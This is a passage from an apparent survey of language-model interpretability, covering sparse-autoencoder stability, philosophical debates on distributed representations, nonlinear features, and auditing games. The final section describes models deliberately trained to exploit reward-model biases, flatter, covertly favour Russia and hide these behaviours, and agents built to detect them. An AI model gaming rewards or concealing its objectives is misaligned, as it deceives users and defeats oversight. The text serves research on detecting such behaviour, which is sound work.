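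Two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, had 42% of their latents in common. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while using more latents reduced it.

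At least some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so an auditor who trained only that SAE could not have found a latent like it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 seeds for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three designs, each with 16,384 latents and about 60 active per token.

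| Design | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies differ in their models, list lengths and matching rules. In both, an L1 penalty made the latents more repeatable than TopK did. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the L1 penalty also made the reconstruction less accurate.

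The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, yet the damage was still much smaller. This is only partly reassuring in an audit, since a latent that matters on rare inputs hardly changes the average. The labels of unstable latents also described fragments of spelling more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels of stable latents.

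The researchers suggest that many latents are unstable because SAEs can divide the same region of activation space in different ways. If several features lie in one plane, one SAE might cover it with directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, and another with directions at 30°, 90° and 150°. None of the directions match, but both sets span the plane. In artificial data with 20 features in one plane and 80 ordinary features, latents for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, while latents for the 80 almost always did.

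In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same space as those of another. That space has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole, so some overlap is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but that they haven't shown it always causes them.

More training doesn't solve the problem. The share of unstable latents in a TopK SAE levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that good scores on functional tests don't guarantee reproducible features. Combining runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable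 latents. They also mention that others have tried tying latents to typical data points or training the SAE on text that the model itself generated.

Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the latents match the model's features. If the penalty favours nine colour–shape compounds, it favours them in every run, so all the SAEs may learn the same wrong features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs with an L1 penalty, the most repeatable of the three designs. An auditor can use a second seed to discard accidental latents, but not to detect an error that both runs share.

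### Untrained networks as a control

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are readable only when the model has learned something. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left networks that can't predict text. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activations, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE, and measured how well each label identified the tokens that activate its latent.

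In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to nearly chance when the trained model received a new random input vector for each occurrence of a token, so the similarity was not due to the test giving everything a good score.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already in the text. If the word "serendipitous" always enters the network as the same vector, its activations can remain distinctive after passing through random layers. An SAE can then learn a latent for the word, and a labeller can describe that latent perfectly. Latents in a random network tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas those in a trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

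When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many labels still scored well. A good label score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Repeatability is a better test. An auditor can measure both label scores and repeatability on an untrained copy of the model.

### The part that no latent explains

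The SAEs in the table above leave 11–17% of the variance unexplained. Any feature that lies only in this remainder is missing from the list, so the auditor has no label for it. Elman found that variance is a poor guide to importance.

Longer lists reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling of the list reduced it by 18% and the last by 6%. Chanin and colleagues also cite a study by Joshua Engels and others, which found that some of the error doesn't break down into linear directions. If so, adding more directions can't remove all of it.

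The remainder looks smaller when measured by its effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction preserved 98% of the benefit the model gets from having the activations. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens.

When researchers study the effect of one latent, they sometimes add the SAE's error back so that the reconstruction doesn't itself change the model's output. This isolates the latent's effect better, but an unlabelled part of the activations still contributes to the output.

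### What each design assumes about concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that some disagreements between SAEs follow from their designs. Each design allows a latent to be active only in regions of a certain shape. A latent can respond to one concept and nothing else only if the activation vectors with that concept fill a region of that shape.

| Design | Region where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
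|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | A set of pyramids that widen outwards from a point | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

For example, suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no added constants. For the activation vector (3, 4), their readings are 3 and 4. A ReLU SAE keeps both, while a TopK SAE with K = 1 keeps only the second because its reading is larger. If the vector shrinks to (0.3, 0.4), the TopK SAE still keeps the second latent, but a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.5 keeps neither. Which latents are kept depends on the vector's angle in the TopK SAE and on how far the vector extends along each direction in the JumpReLU SAE.

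TopK works better for some concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, and that number doesn't equally suit a concept that lies along one line and a concept that needs a plane, as the days of the week appear to. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data and real activations, and report that each missed concepts that broke its assumptions. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for both complications and found concepts that the others missed. Their argument implies that no design is right for every model, so they don't present SpaDE as a universal solution.

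Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make the opposing case that a correct list can exist and that researchers can find it. They assume that a set of underlying variables, such as whether an image contains an elephant, generates the data. They then combine two mathematical results:

1. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify the data represents the variables linearly. The vector for an elephant and a pink ball together is then the sum of the two separate vectors, and they found this to be approximately true in an image model.
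2. If few variables are active at a time and some further conditions hold, sparse coding recovers them from the vectors. Only their order on the list remains undetermined.

If all the conditions hold, two auditors should get the same features, but an SAE can easily fall short of this. In Chanin and colleagues' study, the features in the artificial data were linear and sparse and the list had exactly the right length, but one feature implied another and the SAE merged them. Many ordinary concepts imply others, as "greyhound" implies "dog". So the guarantee is a reason to look for better methods, but it doesn't justify trusting a list from a current SAE.

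### Circuits in the model's own neurons

An auditor can avoid many of these choices by using the model's own neurons, which don't depend on a second network's seed or length. Arora and colleagues answer the usual objection, that a behaviour involves too many neurons to study, with tests of subject–verb agreement. They compared neurons with SAE latents as parts of circuits (small sets of components that carry out one task).

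The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers ranked components by their estimated influence on the choice of verb and took the top ones as the circuit. To test a circuit, they set every component outside it to that component's average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's components to their averages. With a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons, the model kept nearly all of its preference in the first test and lost nearly all of it in the second. Circuits made of SAE latents were not meaningfully smaller.

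This result holds for the activations inside the MLP block, not for the block's outputs. It also depends on a newer method for estimating influence, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input. With an older method, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The main test covers only one grammatical rule in simple sentences, though the researchers also traced a chain of reasoning from a city to its state to the state's capital.

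Neurons have an advantage over SAEs because they leave none of the MLP activations unexplained, while an SAE's reconstruction error could enter the circuit as an unlabeled component. But a small circuit of neurons isn't necessarily readable. Two hundred neurons may control the verb even if many of them also respond to other things. The list of neurons is fixed for one model, but retraining the model from different random weights would give different neurons.

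### Matching codes across networks

Philosophers argued about that last problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's content is its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in different networks can't be compared, because the networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and even if the numbers match, the axes may stand for different things. If so, they argued, it would make no sense to say that two networks, or two people, share a concept or even have similar ones.

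In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing distances within each network instead of positions. They trained networks to sort colours into categories, varying the number of hidden units and the way the inputs encoded the colours. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden patterns of every pair of colours, then correlated these distances across networks. Networks trained on the same task arranged the colours similarly, even with different encodings and numbers of hidden units.

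An invented example shows how this works for networks of different sizes:

| Colour | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (2.67, 1.33, −2.67) |

In both networks, the distance is 3 from red to orange, 4 from red to blue, and 5 from orange to blue. The distances match perfectly even though no unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other.

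This counters the claim that different networks have nothing in common to compare. It also fits the results for NETtalk, where separately trained networks grouped sounds in nearly the same way although their units didn't match. Leask and colleagues describe a later method, model stitching, which also tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers insert layers from one network into another, and if the combined network still performs well, the two networks' representations are probably closely aligned.

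Neither method identifies single features. Rotating an activation space leaves all the distances in it unchanged, so the distances can't show which directions the network uses. They also can't be used to distinguish six latents from nine, because both lists rebuild the same nine vectors for coloured shapes, and so the same distances between them. The problem remains even when the axes are the same. Two SAEs trained with different seeds describe the same activation space, so researchers can compare their latents' directions directly, but many latents in one SAE still have no match in the other.

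Agreement on distances can also hide a rare feature. Among 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. A feature active on only one input can affect 999 of those distances, or 0.2%. Two networks could therefore agree almost perfectly by Laakso and Cottrell's measure even if only one has the feature an auditor is looking for.

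## Concepts that no single feature carries

Even a perfectly repeatable list of latents could lack some concepts, because a network may not encode every concept along one fixed direction. A concept's pattern may change with its context, depend on the relation between other features, or lie along a curve. A network may also contain knowledge that no feature represents.

### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

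In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Smolensky asked what pattern in a distributed network would represent coffee. Using a set of imagined microfeatures, he subtracted the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, had suggested this method in a 1984 debate. The last column of the table adds an invented comparison, in which a can of ground coffee replaces the cup.

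| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference for the cup | Difference for the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
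| Brown powder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown powder touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction leaves a pattern for coffee in a cup, not coffee in general. The pattern includes curved sides, which are the shape of the cup, and "brown liquid touching porcelain", which belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. It shares only the burnt smell with the pattern for coffee in a can, and the cosine between the two patterns is 0.26. Smolensky concluded that coffee is a "context-dependent constituent". Context in a distributed pattern changes what the coffee part itself contains, whereas the context of the word "coffee" in a written sentence consists of the words around it.

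A difference-of-means direction comes from the same arithmetic, but with averages over many texts instead of single patterns. If all the texts mention cups, the result is a direction for coffee in cups, and the label "coffee" is too broad. Comparing prompts for honesty and deception carries the same risk. Kumar's probes, for example, detected the effect of a deceptive instruction even in correct answers.

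An auditor can do better by averaging over several contexts. The average of the two difference patterns in the table has a weight of 1 for the burnt smell and 0.5 for each of the other six units that coffee activates. Coffee raises a probe's reading along this direction by 3 for a cup and 2 for a can, so the same probe detects both. Context dependence therefore doesn't rule out a general probe, as long as the contexts have something in common. But coffee growing on a tree has no burnt smell and isn't a brown liquid or powder, so this probe would miss it.

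Testing whether the model uses the concept is harder. The two contexts share only the burnt-smell unit, and switching it off leaves four of the five units that indicate coffee in a cup. If the model's answer didn't change, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of coffee.

Smolensky imagined his patterns rather than measuring them, and he admitted that his microfeatures were cruder than those of a real network. He thought the coffee patterns would overlap enough for a network to treat them alike, much as a conventional program treats every copy of a symbol alike. Results from language models vary by concept. The coffee latent that Ronge and colleagues tested also responded to German and Japanese words for coffee, while Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent did not respond to the French phrase.

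In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith describes latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Their meanings looked narrower in the texts that activated them most. He argues that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it and may differ between computations.

In these cases, the audit fails to establish what the feature means because no single label is right in every context. Using a group of directions, one per context, solves this problem for the contexts the auditor has tried. The difference is worth calculating separately in each context before averaging, to check how well the results agree.

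### Who loves whom

A sum of feature directions represents which things are present but not how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network only adds its duck vector to its capybara vector, it represents this scene the same way as a capybara perched on a duck. The problem of recording which thing has which role is called the binding problem.

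In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn turned the problem of representing who does what to whom into a general challenge to connectionism. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that models of the mind built on structured symbols explain this, since both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. A network that only activates "John", "loves" and "Mary" can't tell the two thoughts apart. A network with a separate unit for each thought can, but it might have a unit for one and not the other. Connectionists could build structured symbols out of units, but that would only implement the kind of system they hoped to replace.

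Smolensky replied that the argument applied only to networks with extremely local codes. His tensor products, which he published in full in 1990, give a distributed code a structure:

1. Each role has a pattern, and so does each thing that can fill a role.
2. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every entry of the filler's pattern by every entry of the role's pattern. Each product is the activation of one unit.
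3. To represent the whole structure, add up the results for all the roles.

Suppose John's pattern is (1, 0) and Mary's is (0, 1), while the role "lover" is (0.6, 0.8) and the role "loved" is (−0.8, 0.6). Binding then takes four units:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mary loves John | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

We find the lover in the first sentence by projecting each pair of units onto the "lover" pattern. Units 1 and 2 give 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and units 3 and 4 give −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which represents John.

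An auditor could also find a direction that detects John in either role. With the weights (−0.2, 1.4, 0, 0), the reading is 1 for both sentences, and the weights (0, 0, −0.2, 1.4) do the same for Mary. Both labels would be correct, but since neither reading changes between the sentences, an auditor who relied on them could not tell who loves whom. The two directions therefore give an incomplete description. Using four directions, one for each pairing of a name with a role, would make it complete.

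Binding fillers to roles takes many units in a large network because each pairing of a filler entry with a role entry needs its own unit. Binding a filler of 1,000 entries to a role of ten, for example, takes 10,000 units. Later methods compress the product back into the original number of units, but the fillers can then be recovered only approximately.

It isn't clear that trained networks use such codes. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks. The philosophical dispute also remained open. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* criticizes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that Smolensky's supposed counterexample does not refute their conclusion. According to *Classicism, Connectionism, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky recalled that the exchange ended with neither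 side persuaded. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether a tensor product is a new kind of representation or a version of an old one, because the names alone are not enough to read it in either case.

### Echoes, rare pairs and arbitrary tags

Wattenberg and Viégas also consider a binding method that is closer to what attention does in a language model. To store the ordered pair of x and y, the network leaves x as it is and transforms y with a fixed matrix A before adding it:

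z = x + Ay

If A is a random rotation of a large space, the direction Av for a feature v is nearly perpendicular to v. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn both directions, although they stand for the same concept in different positions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies "echo features". With m concepts, the SAE finds 2m latents, and with a list of three items it would find 3m.

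Echoes could explain why a direction that detects a concept well sometimes steers it badly. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each token in this way, and v is a direction for toxic language. A researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". The previous word's toxicity appears there as Av, so the probe learns that direction. If the next word depends mostly on v, removing Av will change little. The probe detects toxicity well, but the removal test misleadingly suggests that the model barely uses it. Removing both directions, each in the right proportion, would fix the test.

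Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that this argument is speculative. A probe may also steer badly because it has learned a correlated property. To test for echoes, they propose checking whether one matrix maps many latents onto apparent duplicates. If it does, the duplicates are probably echoes, and an auditor could also use the matrix to organise the list.

Tensor products would cause more trouble, because 1,000 concepts can form up to a million ordered pairs, each with its own direction. Bricken and colleagues found no latent for English prepositions in general, but they did find one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. This is consistent with pairs having their own directions but doesn't prove it. Some pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common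 enough to get a latent while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call such undiscovered features "dark matter".

Some relations may not have a readable direction even in principle. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models seem to mark related tokens with matching tags. For example, in "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", the tokens for Alice and Paris would carry similar vectors in part of the activation space, and those for Bob and Rome would carry a different pair of similar vectors. Each pair's tags only have to differ from those of other pairs in the same text. Alice's tag could be (3, 1) in one text and (−2, 5) in another, so no label would describe what either value means.

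An auditor who reads one token at a time therefore can't interpret a tag, however many latents the SAE has, because the information lies in a comparison between two tokens. Researchers have already read grammar in this way from BERT, an earlier language model. After a suitable linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. This would happen if each step in the tree added a perpendicular vector of length 1, since two steps would then give a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training SAEs on the differences between tokens, which might reveal latents for relations.

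### Days of the week on a circle

A concept can also need several directions because its values form a shape that does not fit on a line. Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51° apart, starting with Monday at (1, 0).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
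| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

This code makes calendar arithmetic easy. To find the day two days later, the network rotates the vector by 103°, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

A probe for Monday works well on this code, since only Monday has a first coordinate above 0.8. An SAE might learn seven latents, one per day, each with a good label, but the list wouldn't show that the network treats the days as a cycle. Testing the Monday latent by removing its direction would also mislead, because this sets every day's first coordinate to zero. Tuesday moves from (0.62, 0.78) to (0, 0.78), and the circle collapses into a line. An auditor would see errors about other days and might wrongly conclude that the Monday latent has a second meaning.

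In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models. They called a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it doesn't break down into independent features or into features that never occur together. A code for coloured shapes is reducible because colour and shape are independent. The two coordinates of a weekday depend on each other, since the first can be 1 only if the second is 0. The researchers grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In some of these reconstructions, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles.

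The picture alone leaves some doubt, because the circle could also be seven separate points that happen to lie in a ring. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, and intervened on the circular part of the activations. The results supported the view that the models use the circle as a unit in this arithmetic. An auditor can account for a feature of this kind by testing two directions together. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the transformations placing such shapes in superposition suggest networks can learn something like the matrix binding described above.

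Later work found curves that span more than two dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line along a twisting curve in a small part of its activation space. Each latent responds to a range of counts, and together the latents cover the curve in overlapping pieces. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the current length with the maximum. A researcher who looked at only one latent would see a detector for a certain range of line lengths and miss the comparison.

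Curves may also affect how many other concepts an SAE finds. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath (2025) showed with a mathematical model that, under some conditions, an SAE can keep improving its reconstruction by using more latents to divide a few curves into ever smaller pieces. It then learns far fewer features than it has latents. They left open whether this happens in SAEs trained on real language models. If it does, adding latents would do little to help an SAE find the concepts it is missing.

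### When size carries the information

When a concept is represented on a circle, reading a few directions together still recovers it. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a code for which even this doesn't work. They trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence, rather than a separate set for each, and distinguished the positions by order of magnitude.

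A simplified version has two tokens, A and B, and three positions with strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A gives a reading of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 along A's direction. Now suppose an auditor wants to know whether the second token is A:

- If it is A, the reading is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11.
- If it is B, the reading is 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01.

No threshold separates the two lists. The reading for B doesn't help, because it always equals 1.11 minus the reading for A. One has to identify the first token, subtract it, and look at what is left. This is why Csordás and colleagues compared the code to an onion.

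They tested it by learning a scaling factor for each position and using it to replace single tokens in the networks' memory. Only this kind of intervention worked in the smallest networks. Larger networks had linear codes. The smallest networks' code resembles packing two numbers into the digits of one, a method that Elhage and colleagues doubted networks would use much. Their doubt may still be justified for language models, which have far more units than these networks and do much more than copy.

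When a network does use such a code, a linear audit can't tell whether the concept is present, even if it uses more directions. The auditor needs a nonlinear decoder designed for that code, and has to guess the code's form before designing one.

### Seventeen facts in one set of weights

Probes and SAEs read activations, which last only while the network processes an input, but a network's lasting knowledge is in its weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that this knowledge may not come in separate pieces.

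They began with the ordinary view of belief, which holds that a person can gain or lose a single belief, and that a particular belief may or may not cause a particular thought. In one example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have spent the night at the hotel and come back on that train, and Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. On the ordinary view, there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

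Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network has 16 input units (eight for the animal and eight for the property), four hidden units and one output unit, so everything it learned is in 68 weights and five constants. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new statements, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

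Ramsey and colleagues trained a network on a set of statements that included "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur". No part of the network stores only the fact that dogs have fur. Each of the two statements switches on eight input units, and they share six of these, so weakening the connections from the "Dogs have fur" units to make the network forget that fact would probably damage the fact about cats. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, but none of the differences amounted to a stored sentence about fish. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular fact played a part in one of the network's answers.

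Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them don't exist. Critics objected that such small networks would not scale up and that people can learn one fact at a time without retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these objections, even if correct, bear only on whether human memory works like the networks and leave the conditional claim intact.

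Other critics suggested that each belief is the pattern of hidden activity that its statement produces. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of the first network had activations of 21%, 75%, 73% and 12%. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep thousands of beliefs while thinking about something else, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive. They conceded that someone might yet discover a hidden code that stores each fact separately, which would seriously undermine their argument. Interpretability researchers have since looked for such codes, though mostly in activations.

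In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Egan (1995) objected that a distributed state can still be a cause. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease even if the complex of molecules that makes up the gene has no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could cause an action without corresponding to a distinct part of a network. Andy Clark also argued that a single belief can be a cause even when it is stored thoroughly mixed with other beliefs, but Stich did not accept this.

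In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered as a counterexample a simple network whose distributed representations, they claimed, can be separately active or inactive. Egan cites it as a case in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey disagreed, arguing that no part of the network is both truly distributed and truly separable.

Egan's objection seems right about causes, but it doesn't help an auditor much. If a belief is real only at a higher level of description, someone who inspects weights or units one at a time still won't find it. A single weight or unit fails on both use and completeness for the stored fact. A group of weights passes on both only if changing it affects that fact and leaves the others intact, and in Ramsey and colleagues' network the smallest such group might be nearly the whole network. That network is an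 extreme example, though, because it has only four hidden units. The six neurons for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B show that a large model can store at least some of its knowledge in a small, separable group.

### Weak and strong versions of the linear hypothesis

The cases in this section count against some versions of the linear representation hypothesis and leave others untouched. Smith separates two versions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*:

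- The weak version holds that networks represent some or many features as directions.
- The strong version holds that they represent all, or nearly all, features as directions.

Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is considerable and the strong version is probably false. Csordás and colleagues' smallest networks are a counterexample to the strong version, at least as a claim about all neural networks. Tags and circles are harder to classify because both lie in linear subspaces, but no single direction has the right meaning.

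He adds that researchers often also assume that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. This could be false even if the strong version were true. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. A network could store such a counter along one direction, but the counter wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so examples of text that activate it would look meaningless. A catalogue of labelled features could completely describe a model only if both the strong version and this assumption were true.

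The strong version is difficult to test. A reader of Smith's essay pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a network that violates it from one whose directions are merely unreadable. Smith agreed, but said that stronger versions do seem to predict that a large enough SAE will converge on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later work found that SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their latents. This doesn't support the strong version, although faults in the SAEs could also explain it.

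### Knowing how without a feature

Smith's main reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that a system must explicitly represent whatever it knows. A line of a program, a cell in a spreadsheet and a feature with its own direction are all explicit representations. Dennett held that knowledge can also be tacit, meaning that the system is simply disposed to behave in the right way.

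A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how a knight moves and apply it. But the player also has to know how to apply the rule. If that required another explicit rule, applying the second rule would require a third, and so on without end. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting a rule. A network could do so from the start, with a collection of circuits that produce legal knight moves and no feature for the rule.

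Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better average result. An auditor could find a variable that records the decision, but the reasons might not be recorded anywhere because they are spread over the whole search. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights, but the example shows that a system can act on knowledge that no feature represents.

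This weakens one common argument for longer lists of latents. Templeton and colleagues found no latent for some London boroughs and took this as evidence that their list was incomplete. The inference is sound if the model's knowledge of a borough requires a direction for it. If some of this knowledge is tacit, a larger SAE may never find the missing latents, or may learn some that the model doesn't use.

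Goals and deception raise the same problem with higher stakes. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal. Their behaviour results from many separate habits, each of which could have an innocent label. A language model could likewise deceive people systematically without a feature for deception. Asking whether such a feature is present, or anything else about it, would then not reveal the deception. Examining a group of features would help only if the group included those for the separate habits and the auditor worked out what they do together. Smith therefore expects searches for features to help find examples of worrying behaviour, but he doubts that a catalogue of features could guarantee its absence.

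## How feature-level tools perform in audits of language models

Researchers can use auditing games to test Smith's expectation that searching for features will turn up examples of worrying behaviour. In an auditing game, they train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can count how often auditors miss it, which they couldn't do in a real audit.

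### One game, played by people and by agents

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game in which teams audited a language model. The model had been trained to believe that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, share certain biases, such as favouring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. The teams' methods included questioning the model, analysing its training data and reading its activations with an SAE. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

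Four results are too few to show what the SAE added. Auditors differ in skill, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a version that avoids these problems by having language-model agents play the same game many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

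Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning the auditing game. In one published example, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. An auditor who only chats with the model has to think of bottled water before asking about it, so a tool can help by suggesting the topic, even if it proves nothing. But this evidence comes from one model, and Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

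### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench has enough models to compare tools across many kinds of behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained each one into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

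The four copies differ in how they learned the behaviour and how well they hide it. Two learned from example conversations that display it, and two from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour. One copy of each pair learned only from examples of evasive answers, while the other had stronger training that also penalised confessions.

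An automated investigator then audits each model:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questions the target in ordinary chat. In most set-ups it also has one additional tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model judges whether any of the ten is correct.
4. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each target and tool.

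The 13 set-ups give 11,648 runs in total. The most successful tools use unusual forms of conversation and don't examine the model's internals. For example, they have the model continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or complete an answer that someone else has begun.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain texts, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
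| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
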